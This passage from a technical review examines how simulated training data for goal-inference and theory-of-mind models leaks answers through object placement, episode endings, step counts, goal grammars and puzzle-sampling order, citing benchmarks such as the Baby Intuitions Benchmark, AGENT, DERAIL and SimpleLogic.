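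BC-RNN and Video-RNN scored close to 50%. In about 70% of trials, they predicted that the agent would go to the closer object, whatever it had done before. The distances were balanced, so this rule scored at chance. The networks may have learned the rule in training, if the distances there were less carefully balanced than in the evaluation. In the training episodes with a choice, both objects were next to the agent, so trials were short. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that the networks ignored preferences because recurrent networks may struggle with the longer evaluation trials. If so, the placement of the training objects caused the failure by keeping training trials short, rather than by providing a false clue.

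BC-RNN may have the simpler problem that it never learned to track preferences at all. In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) retrained the three baselines and found that BC-RNN did about ten times worse than BC-MLP on the training episodes with a choice. However, the original paper reports equal errors for the two.

The clearest artifact of the training generator is that the barrier always enclosed the agent, never the object. The baselines scored 98.8% or more when there was no barrier, but between 47.1% and 62.9% when it enclosed the object and the agent needed the key. They had learned to predict a direct walk to the object. This rule caused little error in training because the agent and the key shared a small enclosure and most of the movement came after the barrier was gone.

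The inaccessible-goal scores are less impressive than they look. Stojnić and colleagues point out that a network could do well there by learning only that agents walk to objects and that walls block them. When one object is walled off, such a network predicts well because the other object is the only candidate, but when both are open, it has two candidates and makes a larger error. That difference in error is enough to get the pair right, even if the network hasn't learned what the agent prefers.

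The video transformer scored 80.8% on the preference task, so it can't be mostly following location. But it scored 49.2% on the multi-agent task, so it apparently learned which object gets visited and not who wants it. Hein and Diepold report that it tends to exploit particularities of the training data. IRENE's opposite pattern is harder to explain. Bortoletto and colleagues take its 74.9% on the multi-agent task as evidence that it binds preferences to specific agents, yet it was at chance on the preference task. IRENE may follow both objects and locations, which would cancel out in the preference task, where they conflict, but not in the multi-agent task, where the objects appear all over the grid during familiarization. Or it could be reacting to the new agent for some reason unrelated to preferences. We can't tell which from the scores. The preference task is solvable, since Zhi-Xuan,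 Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, reached 99.7% with a model that has preferences over objects built in.

Infants do slightly better than the baselines here. Stojnić and colleagues showed the preference task to 11-month-olds, who looked longer when the agent went to the other object. The effect was barely statistically significant in both experiments (p = 0.040 with 24 infants and p = 0.049 with 48). The infants showed clear expectations in only two of the six tasks, so their results are a weak standard for the other four.

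All the networks in the table are theory-of-mind models. Gandhi and colleagues did not test the meta-inverse-reinforcement-learning methods of Xu and colleagues or Yu and colleagues, because those methods need to act in the environment and the benchmark provides only recordings. They also linked object and location deliberately, in the evaluation's familiarization trials, and BC-MLP had not encountered that link in training. Its score therefore shows that a network can treat location as the goal when an agent's past behavior fits that reading, even after training that pointed to objects. A generator that builds the same link into every training episode would presumably make this much more likely.

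### When a held-out test contains the same clue

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) is a similar benchmark, with 8,400 animations of agents in 3D scenes. Each trial again shows an agent's past behavior followed by an expected or a surprising ending. In the goal-preference scenario, the agent stands between two objects and has to get past obstacles to reach them. Of the four types of trial in this scenario, types 1.1 and 1.3 have endings with identical obstacles in front of the two objects, while in the endings of types 1.2 and 1.4 the less preferred object has the harder obstacle.

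The training set contains only expected endings, so in types 1.2 and 1.4 the agent always turns away from the harder obstacle. A network can then predict where the agent will go without using the agent's past behavior. Shu and colleagues report that ToMnet-G, their extension of the ToMnet, relied on this cue. It got every pair right in these two types, but only 57% and 67% in the others. People scored between 92% and 97% on all four. The problem is hard to see in the network's overall score for the scenario, which was 84%.

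Real agents avoid hard obstacles, so a network should learn this as a prior. But the network is wrong to use that prior in place of the agent's preference, because an agent that badly wants the object behind the high wall will climb over it.

Gandhi and colleagues provide a single fixed split between training and evaluation tasks. Shu and colleagues retrained their models many times, each time leaving out part of the data and testing on it. In one test, they trained on all but one type of trial within a scenario. In another, they left out a whole scenario and trained on the other three. The table gives ToMnet-G's scores for the goal preferences and cost-reward trade-offs (types 4.1 and 4.2) scenarios. In cost-reward trade-offs, the agent's past behavior shows how much effort it will spend on each object.

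| Type | Harder obstacle in front of the less preferred object? | Nothing left out | Type left out | Scenario left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | No | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| 1.3 | No | 67% | 63% | 63% |
| 4.1 | No | 82% | 48% | 55% |
| 1.2 | Yes | 100% | 90% | 95% |
| 1.4 | Yes | 100% | 88% | 88% |
| 4.2 | Yes | 97% | 48% | 95% |

Leaving type 1.2 out of the training data hardly mattered, because type 1.4 was still there and contains the same cue. Leaving out the whole goal-preference scenario hardly mattered either, because type 4.2 also contains the cue. Someone who looked only at types 1.2 and 1.4 would conclude that ToMnet-G generalizes well.

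The results on type 4.2 are the most revealing. A network trained only on type 4.1, which lacks the cue, scored 48% on type 4.2. A network trained on the three other scenarios scored 95%. It had never seen a trade-off trial, but it had seen types 1.2 and 1.4. It had also seen more data overall, but that should have helped it on type 4.1 as well, where it scored only 55%.

A leave-out test exposes a shortcut only if the part left out lacks the artifact. This happened with type 2.5, part of a scenario about efficient movement, in which the surprising ending shows the agent passing straight through a wall. ToMnet-G got all the type 2.5 pairs right after training on that type, but only 5% after training only on the other types. A score that low suggests that it was predicting a nearly straight path and ignoring the wall. The Bayesian planning model that Shu and colleagues tested for comparison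 scored 95% or more on type 2.5 in all three conditions.

### When distances and orientations are enough

Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that many tasks meant to require theory of mind have solutions that do without it. Most of the networks they discuss learn by reinforcement, and the only pressure on such a network is to collect reward. If the positions of things are enough to determine the right action, the network has no need to represent what another agent sees or wants. They list five kinds of task, each with a possible shortcut:

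| Task | Intended solution | Possible shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid food that a dominant agent can see | Take the dominant agent's perspective | Combine the positions and orientations of the agents with the position of the food |
| Predict where an agent with a false belief will go | Track what each agent believes | Combine positions and distances |
| Cooperate or defect in repeated games | Predict the other player's policy | Copy the other player's last move |
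| Cover three landmarks with three agents | Work out which landmark each partner is heading for | Read the assignment off the starting layout |
| Give hints in the card game Hanabi | Form beliefs about the other players' beliefs | Use statistical regularities of the game |

The shortcuts for the food, false-belief and landmark tasks depend on placement. Aru and colleagues caution that the networks might have used these shortcuts, but don't claim that they did. Elsewhere in the same discussion, however, they write as if networks were known to use shortcuts in such tasks, which goes beyond their evidence.

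Their main example is *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. It adapted an experiment in which a low-ranking chimpanzee went for food that a dominant one could not see. In the paper's gridworld, a subordinate agent earns 1,000 points for eating food out of the dominant agent's sight and loses 1,000 for eating it in view. The dominant agent stands still and sees everything except what is behind it. The most successful subordinate chose correctly in 93% of the cases where it should have taken the food and 99% of the cases where it should have left it alone.

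Labash and colleagues use a gridworld with no obstacles. If the dominant agent faces east, it sees the food unless the food is farther west than the agent, so comparing their east-west coordinates always shows whether the agent sees the food. Labash and colleagues acknowledge that their agents could decide from the dominant agent's orientation and the food's position, whereas the chimpanzee experiments also used barriers to hide food.

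The placement code makes it possible to guess whether the dominant agent can see the food without knowing where that agent is. The agent and the food both appear at random within the same block of 5 by 5 cells, so food at the eastern edge is likely to be in view of an agent that faces east, wherever it stands. A rule that uses only the dominant agent's orientation and the food's position would classify 77% of the starting layouts correctly, compared with 58% for always giving the more common answer. The subordinate did much better than 77%, so it must have used the dominant agent's position as well, but a rule like this could have earned a good deal of reward early in training.

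It is debatable whether comparing coordinates counts as a shortcut here. In a world without obstacles, being in front of an agent and being visible to it are the same thing, so a network that computes one has computed the other. Labash and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the network's internal activity and found that it could usually predict whether the food was in view, but both solutions would produce that information. Putting a wall between the dominant agent and the food would distinguish the two solutions. A network that had only learned to compare positions would leave the hidden food alone, while one that had learned about lines of sight would take it. For the test to be fair, training would have to include some walls, so that the network could learn that they block the view, but not in the arrangement used for the test.

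Aru and colleagues recommend training in open-ended environments with many different tasks, where a single geometric rule is less likely to be enough. This would probably help, but a program still has to lay out those environments, and its placement rules can tie positions to goals in the same ways as before.

### The coin at the end of the level

Placement can also mislead a network trained to pursue a goal itself. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game with procedurally generated levels. The agents earned their reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the far right end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They still got past the obstacles competently, so they had kept their skills but were using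 them for the wrong goal.

The result resembles the placement artifacts above, but it isn't evidence about inferrers. A CoinRun agent learns from its own reward without observing other agents, and nothing in its training requires it to distinguish wanting the coin from wanting to reach the end. An inferrer trains on many agents with different goals. If some want the coin and others want to reach the end, its training labels penalize confusing the two. But when the coin is always at the end, both kinds of agent behave identically, and the inferrer can only guess from how common each goal was in training.

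CoinRun bears more directly on generators whose demonstrators are trained networks, as in Yu and colleagues' experiments. The programmer labels each trajectory with the reward the demonstrator was trained on. If the demonstrator has actually learned to run right, that label is misleading in any world where the coin is somewhere else. The inferrer would then learn that an agent running past a coin is pursuing the coin.

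## How do trajectory length and episode endings give the answer away?

Even if a generator places objects fairly, the agent's recorded path can reveal the goal in two other ways. If an episode stops when the agent reaches its goal, the last frame shows the agent at the goal, and an inferrer can ignore every earlier frame. If agents always take the shortest path, the number of steps rules out every object at a different distance, even when the inferrer can't see where the agent ended up. None of the experiments below tests a meta-learned reward-inference system. The evidence on endings comes mostly from imitation learning and single-task reward learning, and the evidence on length comes from theory-of-mind models and some arithmetic.

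### When the last frame shows the goal

In the gridworld of Rabinowitz and colleagues, an episode ends when the agent steps on any of the four objects. In their first experiment on goals, the ToMnet receives one complete past episode, and the last move usually takes the agent onto its favorite object. A network that only identified the object at the end of the path would do well without learning how a path relates to a goal. It would fail when walls cut the agent off from its favorite, because the agent then goes to another object it can reach, or hits the 31-step limit if it can reach none.

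This lookup does not count as leakage under the goal-swap test. All four objects end the episode, so the same moves would stop at the same cell whichever object the agent preferred. A program that ended the episode only at the agent's own goal would fail the test, because an agent that crossed a decoy would keep walking, and where the recording stopped would depend on the label.

Even without leakage, the lookup is a shortcut if people want to use the inferrer before the agent has finished. A household robot isn't much help if it can identify the goal only once someone is holding the cup. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) describes goal recognition as inferring an agent's goal from a partial sequence of its actions.

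A second version of the ToMnet experiment removes most of this clue. The network receives a single snapshot (one state and one action) from each of up to ten past worlds. One snapshot rarely identifies the favorite, since a step to the left may lead toward two objects. A snapshot from another world, where the objects are in different places, may rule one of them out. Predictions improved with more snapshots, and this version produced the embeddings that clearly showed the agents' favorite objects. The ToMnet can therefore infer a preference from the direction of travel. It is less clear whether it also did so when given complete episodes, because those contain an easier clue. Removing the last few steps from the past episodes at test time would show how much it relied on them.

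Some goals can't be identified from the last frame. In *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) worked with BabyAI, a gridworld in which agents follow written instructions. The last frame is enough to tell whether an agent obeyed "go to the yellow key", but not "pick up a box in front of you", which depends on where the box was when the agent started. They therefore added memory to the network that evaluates the agent's behavior. They also note that earlier work on imitating instructions had used only instructions that could be verified from the final observation. A generator whose goals are all objects to reach has the same limitation.

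### What the number of steps reveals

Suppose four equally likely objects are 3, 7, 7 and 12 steps from the start, and the agent always takes a shortest path. An inferrer that knows only the layout and the number of steps can identify the nearest object from a 3-step episode and the farthest from a 12-step one. After a 7-step episode it has to guess between two objects. Its accuracy is

(1 + ½ + ½ + 1) / 4 = 75%,

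compared with 25% for guessing. With equally likely goals, this accuracy is always the number of different distances divided by the number of objects. A bigger grid tends to have fewer ties and so makes the clue stronger.

Rabinowitz and colleagues' planners come close to this ideal case. They choose randomly between equally good moves, which changes the path's shape but not its length.

Pauses and detours weaken the clue more slowly than one might expect. The table shows how often the step count alone identifies the goal when the agent adds a random number of pauses or detours, drawn uniformly from zero to the maximum. Each pause adds one step, and each detour adds two because, on a grid without diagonal moves, the agent must make up for every step out of the way with another step.

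| Maximum number added | Accuracy with pauses | Accuracy with detours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 70% | 60% |
| 9 | 48% | 55% |
| 19 | 36% | 53% |

Up to four pauses make little difference because the distances are at least four steps apart. Detours never bring the accuracy below 50%, however many there are, because they add an even number of steps, so an even total always means the object at distance 12. An agent that sometimes moves at random leaves the same clue, unless it also sometimes stays in place, for instance by bumping into a wall. If the agent has a fixed chance of pausing at each step, it will pause more often on long walks, which keeps the totals farther apart than in the table.

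The step count adds nothing if the inferrer sees the agent arrive, but it matters when a programmer cuts the trajectories short to hide the endings. Suppose the program keeps the first half of each trajectory, rounded down. The inferrer now sees 1, 3, 3 or 6 steps, and the count alone still identifies the goal 75% of the time, even if the steps themselves are ambiguous.

Cutting episodes at a random point is better, but it still leaves a clue. In later experiments, with agents that were themselves trained networks, Rabinowitz and colleagues cut the current episode at a random time between its first and last step. With the four objects above, the number of steps before the cut would identify the goal about 50% of the time. Some of that accuracy is legitimate, since an agent still walking after seven steps was not heading straight for a nearer object. The rest is an artifact of the cutting.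 A cut after two steps is four times as likely in a 3-step episode as in a 12-step one, so a short excerpt suggests a near goal. Someone watching a real agent for two steps would get no such hint, because all four walks would still be in progress. The hint would also disappear if the program showed exactly two steps of every episode. These figures don't apply directly to the ToMnet experiments, where agents had to visit a subgoal first, but random cutting creates the same kind of dependence there.

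### Endings in reward and imitation learning

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. Many standard environments end an episode when the robot falls over or the player dies. Christiano and colleagues found that such endings carry information about the task even when the learner can't see the reward, so they removed all variable-length episodes. For the robots, they replaced the ending with a penalty that the learner had to discover. In the Atari games, they kept resetting the game but didn't tell the agent when a life or an episode had ended. They also blacked out the score, since a network could have read the reward from it.

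The developers of imitation, a software library for learning rewards and imitating demonstrations, argue that variable-length episodes can make test results deeply misleading. In CartPole, for example, an episode ends when a pole falls off balance, and in MountainCar it ends when a car reaches the top of a hill. They point out that the learner only has to get the sign of the reward right in these environments, which is a single bit, so it doesn't need to know anything about what the demonstrator was trying to do with the pole or the car. If every step is worth a constant c, an episode of T steps is worth c × T. The best plan in CartPole with a positive c is therefore to keep the pole up so that the episode lasts, while the best plan in MountainCar with a negative c is to climb the hill quickly to end it.

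Some algorithms build in one of the two signs. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a second network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability D that a step came from the expert rather than the learner. The learner's reward for a step increases with D. One common formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative and so favors long episodes, while another, log D, is never positive and so favors short ones.

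In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed how much a learner can achieve from the reward's sign alone. They used the first formula with an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5, so every step earned about 0.69. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot must hop forward without falling, the learner scored around 1,000 points, about a third of the expert's score and more than behavior cloning achieved with demonstrations. The developers of the imitation library cite this result as GAIL reaching a third of expert performance without seeing any demonstrations. That claim is somewhat broader than the original finding, which comes from a single environment that rewards survival.

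When the built-in sign is wrong for the task, even good demonstrations may not help. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with three states, in which the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Suppose the learner goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again and then to the goal. The step back earns almost nothing because the expert never takes it, but the learner is rewarded twice for going from state 1 to state 2. With their discriminator values (D is 0.5 for that step and 2/3 for the last one) and rewards discounted by 1% per step, the route with the loop earns 2.44 and the direct route earns 1.78. In a task with a simulated robot arm, a learner with this reward formula failed completely despite 600 demonstrations by people.

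*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduces a set of very small tasks that each test one feature of a reward- or imitation-learning algorithm. Two of the tasks isolate the bias toward long or short episodes. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state and end the episode. Every step is worth +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should keep going, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should end the episode at once.

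Freire and colleagues trained three implementations of GAIL on demonstrations from an optimal expert. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third succeeded on EarlyTerm− and failed on EarlyTerm+. A comparison on a single task with variable-length episodes could therefore have ranked the third implementation above or below the other two.

### Why correcting the bias leaves the leak open

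Kostrikov and colleagues trace the bias to how these algorithms treat the end of an episode. The learner receives no reward after that point, so ending early lowers its total if steps earn a positive reward and raises it if they earn a negative one. To correct this, they add an absorbing state, which the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves, and the algorithm learns a reward for it as for any other state. If the expert finishes quickly and the learner doesn't, the absorbing state is more typical of the expert, so the algorithm rewards the learner for reaching it. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

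The learner now gets the sign from the demonstrations instead of the formula, which is an improvement, but in CartPole and MountainCar the sign is still all it needs. The imitation developers note that the correction only lets every algorithm exploit the leak equally well. The environment's designer chose which events end an episode, usually because they count as success or failure, and the learner still benefits from that choice.

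In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) measured how much an episode's ending helps the learner in five small gridworld tasks. In one condition, the learner had no demonstrations and received the same penalty at every step. They also tested their own version of Kostrikov and colleagues' correction, and the reward log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. The table gives the success rates, each based on 60 episodes.

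| Task | What ends the episode, apart from the time limit | Constant penalty, no demonstrations | Absorbing-state correction | Reward of either sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Reaching the goal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DoorKey | Reaching the goal behind a locked door | 25% | 83% | 100% |
| GoToDoor | Opening any of four doors | 38% | 26% | 97% |
| RedBlueDoors | Opening the blue door, even if the red one is still shut | 0% | 70% | 91% |
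| DistShift | Reaching the goal or touching lava | 65% | 76% | 97% |

In the Empty task, the ending is enough to solve the problem. The only way to stop the penalties is to reach the goal, so success there is no evidence that an algorithm has learned from demonstrations. In RedBlueDoors, the learner has to open the red door first, and the quickest way to end the episode is to skip it. An ending therefore gives away most when it always means success. (For GoToDoor, Jena and colleagues' text gives 25%, the chance that the nearest of four doors is the right one, while their table gives 38%.)

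The absorbing-state correction does poorly in GoToDoor, probably because all endings lead to the same absorbing state. The learner can learn that the expert's episodes end, but the reward for the absorbing state doesn't depend on which door was opened. Jena and colleagues describe the reward that can be positive or negative as unbiased, and it did best in these tasks, but all five tasks reward finishing. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that the same formula tends to be negative early in training, when the discriminator easily tells the learner from the expert, and that this can lead learners to end episodes early in tasks where they should survive.

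The more thorough solution is a fixed horizon, where every episode runs for the same number of steps whatever happens. The imitation library's developers recommend evaluating reward and imitation learning only with fixed horizons. By default, the library doesn't allow GAIL and two other algorithms to train on episodes of variable length. Behavior cloning is exempt because it learns from individual steps and can't exploit the endings. The developers accept a few other exceptions, such as tasks where the ending is trivial compared with the behavior. If a robot has to solve a Rubik's cube, for example, ending the episode when it falls over reveals very little. Even in these cases, they ask researchers to disclose the leak prominently.

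A fixed horizon doesn't by itself keep an inferrer from using how an episode ends. If the agent reaches its goal and stands there until time runs out, the last frame still shows the goal. If the program fills the remaining frames with blanks, the inferrer can find the original length by counting the frames that aren't blank. Fixed-horizon evaluation was designed for learners that act in an environment, where the main concern is when the episode stops, but an inferrer also sees where the agent is when it stops.

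### Length as evidence of effort

Hiding every difference in length would also remove real information. People reasonably conclude that someone who walks past one café to reach another prefers the second, and Gandhi and colleagues cite evidence that infants also infer how much an agent values an object from how much effort the agent makes.

The mixed population of ToMnet agents, in which a fifth are penalized 0.5 per move instead of 0.01, illustrates this inference. Twenty extra steps reduce an ordinary agent's reward by 0.2, which is usually worthwhile to reach a favorite object with a reward of nearly 1. For an agent with the higher penalty, more than two extra steps lose more reward than any object could provide. An agent that takes a long detour must therefore be an ordinary one with a strong preference for the object it chose.

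Now suppose an agent takes the closest of four objects. Assume, to keep the arithmetic simple, that agents with high move costs always do this and that any object is equally likely to be the favorite. Ordinary agents take the closest object a quarter of the time, so the probability that this agent has high move costs is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.5.

The probability that the object is the agent's favorite is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.63. This explains the ToMnet's less confident forecasts for such agents. An inferrer that had learned to ignore distance would miss the difference.

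The useful measure is how many more steps the agent takes than the alternatives would require. If every object is 12 steps away, a 12-step walk is little evidence of how strong a preference is. Testing whether a network has learned about effort or only about length requires cases in which the two do not vary together. The Baby Intuitions Benchmark includes such a control.

In the efficiency tasks from Gandhi and colleagues, the network is first shown an agent walking around a barrier to reach an object. The barrier then disappears or moves. In one version of the test, the agent in the unexpected ending follows its old curved path, although a shorter one is now available. The curved path also takes longer, and a longer trial offers more chances for a large error, so the path's length could affect the score even if the network has learned nothing about efficiency. To control for this, they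 start the object closer to the agent in the unexpected ending, so that the inefficient path takes as long as the efficient one.

The baselines scored above 99% in the time control, higher than with the longer path. If they had relied on duration, their scores should have fallen toward 50%. The networks had apparently learned what an efficient path looks like. But the two recurrent networks hadn't learned to estimate how much effort a particular agent makes, since they still expected efficient movement from agents that had taken pointless detours from the start.

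A generator for reward inference can build a similar control from two seven-step walks, one to the nearest object and one that passes up an object three steps away. The second walk is much better evidence of a strong preference, but a network that only counts steps would infer the same preference strength from both.

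## How do goal grammars and sampling order leave telltale frequencies?

So far, nearly every simulated agent has had a single object as its goal. Many generators also produce composite goals, such as fetching a key and then a ball. They build these from a goal grammar, a set of weighted rules for combining simple goals into larger ones. The weights determine how often each goal occurs, which makes them part of the inferrer's prior. Filters that a programmer adds later can change those frequencies unnoticed. The order in which the program samples the parts of a problem can also make the answer correlate with a superficial feature, such as the problem's size. None of the experiments below tests a reward-inference system, and the best-controlled ones use logic puzzles.

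### From weights to frequencies

A grammar might make each goal a single object with probability 0.6 and a pair of subgoals with probability 0.4. Each subgoal is drawn by the same rules, so a pair can contain further pairs. Most goals involve only one object, but about 15% involve five or more, and the average is three.

Suppose the programmer decides to reject any goal more complex than a pair of single objects. Such a pair comes up with probability 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144, so among the goals that survive, the share of single-object goals is

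0.6 / (0.6 + 0.144) ≈ 0.81.

The code still chooses a single object with probability 0.6, but 81% of the agents in the data want a single object. If the programmer had enforced the same limit by making both parts of every pair single objects, the share would have stayed at 60%. The two programs can produce exactly the same goals, but pairs make up 19% of the data from one and 40% from the other.

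Later filters raise the share of single-object goals further. If the simulated agents complete 95% of single-object goals but only 60% of pairs, and the program keeps only successful trajectories, the share rises from 81% to 87%.

Suppose an inferrer sees a long walk that is three times as likely if the agent wants a pair as if it wants a single object. If 60% of goals are single objects, the probability that the agent wants a pair is 67%. If 81% are, the probability falls to 42%, so the programmer's choice between rejecting goals and limiting them has changed the best guess to a single object. Counting the goals in the finished dataset would reveal this difference, which can't be seen from the weights in the code.

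### Two goal grammars in use

XLand is a simulated 3D world in which DeepMind trained game-playing agents. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) describe a grammar that builds XLand's goals from 212 basic conditions, such as holding a purple sphere, seeing an opponent or being near a yellow cube. A goal consists of one or more options, each a list of conditions (or their negations) that must all be true at once. The player earns reward whenever at least one option is met. With three options of three conditions each, the grammar can express more than 10¹⁸ different goals.

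Random sampling doesn't necessarily cover a space this large evenly. Stooke and colleagues defined a game's competitiveness as the fraction of situations rewarding at least one player in which some other player earns nothing. If one player wants to hold a yellow sphere and the other wants to be near a yellow pyramid, three of the four possible outcomes reward someone and one of them rewards both, so the competitiveness is 2/3. When they drew conditions and options at random, they almost never got a fully competitive game, because that requires every option of one player to contradict every option of the other.

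Their solution was to search for games with a chosen level of competitiveness. The program starts from a random game and edits one player's goal step by step, for example by reversing a condition or by copying an option from the other player and negating it. This supplies the missing kinds of game but probably also creates a new regularity. If the program often builds one goal by negating part of the other, an inferrer that has identified one player's goal can guess part of the other's without observing it. Real opponents often have opposing goals too, but not necessarily as often or in the same way as in the edited games.

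A second filter in XLand selects tasks by difficulty. It accepts a task for training only if a player that acts at random does badly on it, and the agent reliably does better than that player but doesn't already score highly. From the third of five training rounds onward, the accepted games had fewer options and were more competitive, and the opponents were stronger. Stooke and colleagues note that the filter doesn't control these properties directly. Games with fewer options offer fewer ways to earn reward, so a filter that removes easy tasks tends to keep these games. Because the filter depends on the agent's current skill, the frequencies of goals change during training.

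XLand-MiniGrid (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) is a simpler gridworld with a similar grammar. Its generator closely follows the one in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), which extended XLand with rules for transforming objects. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses XLand-MiniGrid. In one sample task, the agent has to put a blue pyramid next to a purple square, which turns the two into a red circle, and then put the red circle next to a green one.

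The generator first picks a goal type with equal probability, then fills in the objects. With the maximum of 70 objects, there are 70 possible "hold this object" goals but 2,415 possible "put these two objects next to each other" goals. If the generator also picks objects evenly, each "hold" goal is about 35 times as common as each "next to" goal. A prior that is uniform over types is therefore not uniform over goals, and a programmer who writes "uniform" may not have considered which one they chose.

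The generator also discards repeated tasks, which can undo equal weights. Suppose a program draws "hold" and "next to" goals equally often and stops once it has 1,000 different goals. If only 70 different "hold" goals exist, they make up at most 7% of the list instead of 50%. The effect is likely to be much smaller in XLand-MiniGrid, where tasks also differ in their rules and extra objects and so repeat less often.

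One of Nikulin and colleagues' experiments gives a rough check on the final mix of goal types. They trained only on tasks with three of these types, which left about 300,000 tasks in each benchmark. If the library's 14 usable types were equally common, three would account for about 214,000 of a million tasks. The actual count is higher, most likely because the generator doesn't use every type (two concern fixed positions instead of objects), but the filtering may also have changed the mix.

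The grammar also affects which objects are present at the start. XLand-MiniGrid places only the raw materials on the grid, so a goal object that a rule has to produce is missing at first, like the red circle in the sample task. An inferrer trained on such data could learn to rule out as goal objects those it sees at the start. The generator weakens this clue by randomly cutting some chains of rules short, which is presumably why the green circle is already there.

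Both environments were built to train agents, and an agent that knows or discovers its own goal has less use for these frequencies. But if someone recorded such agents and used their goals as labels, the inferrer's training data would contain the same frequencies.

### Two ways to sample the same puzzles

The clearest controlled experiment on sampling order used logic puzzles and a language model from 2018. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced a class of puzzles called SimpleLogic. Each puzzle lists facts about Alice, such as "Alice is tender", and rules, such as "If tender and lonely, then elegant". The task is to decide whether Alice has a certain property, and the answer is false unless the facts and rules prove it. The properties come from 150 adjectives whose ordinary meanings don't matter. A puzzle has 5 to 30 adjectives, at most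 four times as many rules as adjectives, and one to three conditions per rule. Its depth, from 0 to 6, is roughly the number of steps in the chain of rules needed to settle the question.

A simple algorithm called forward chaining solves every such puzzle. It starts from the facts, applies each rule whose conditions are all met, adds the conclusions to the facts and repeats until nothing new appears.

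Zhang and colleagues prove that BERT, the language model they trained, can represent this algorithm. In their construction, the first layer converts the text into a list of rules, each with room for three conditions and a conclusion. Each later layer performs one step of forward chaining. Attention, which passes information between parts of the input, copies each conclusion's truth value to the conditions that mention the same adjective. The rest of the layer then adds the three values in each rule. A true condition has a value of at least 0.8 and a false one at most 0.2, so three true conditions add up to at least 2.4 and any other combination to at most 2.2. The conclusion becomes true if the sum exceeds a threshold set between 2.2 and 2.4.

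A network with n layers can handle n − 2 steps in this way. Zhang and colleagues set the weights by hand in a standard 12-layer BERT, and it solved every puzzle up to depth 10. So if a trained BERT fails on SimpleLogic, its size can't be the reason. But the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

To train the network, they needed a way to sample puzzles. Choosing evenly among all possible puzzles doesn't work, because more than 99.99% of them have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules. They therefore wrote two samplers:

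- Rule-Priority picks the number of adjectives, rules and facts at random, fills in the rules and facts, picks a question and works out the answer by forward chaining.
- Label-Priority starts with the answers. It arranges the adjectives in layers and makes each one true or false at random. It then adds rules and facts that agree with these choices, and rejects any rule that would derive a false adjective from true ones.

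Either sampler can produce any puzzle in SimpleLogic, and a puzzle's correct answer doesn't depend on which one produced it. Zhang and colleagues trained one BERT on each sampler's puzzles and a third on a mixture. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each depth. LP* is a slightly modified Label-Priority sampler whose puzzles tend to have more alternative proofs.

| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
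|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
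| Both | LP* | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

Each network did very well on new puzzles from its own sampler and much worse on the other's. On the other sampler's puzzles, the network trained on Rule-Priority fell to 57.3% accuracy at depth 6, not much better than chance. The network trained on Label-Priority scored 53.0% at depth 2 but 69.2% at depth 6. A network that reasoned correctly but could manage only a few steps would get worse with depth, so this improvement suggests that the network used some other feature, which happened to agree with the answer more often in deep puzzles.

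Training on both samplers solved the problem only for those two samplers. On LP*, a minor variation, the network trained on both dropped to 55.2% at depth 6. Adding a second generator to the training data therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will perform well on a third.

This failure differs from those in the worked examples about goals, where the evidence is ambiguous and a perfect Bayesian inferrer would use the generator's frequencies to resolve the ambiguity. A SimpleLogic puzzle contains everything needed to answer it, so the reference posterior is always 0 or 1 and is the same for both samplers. A network that matched this posterior would score 100% on all puzzles. BERT came close on familiar puzzles, but the method it used did not work on others.

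### Cues that come with the problem

BERT used the number of rules as one cue. The answer is "true" for 49.9% of Rule-Priority puzzles with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80 rules, so a network can often guess the answer from the puzzle's length.

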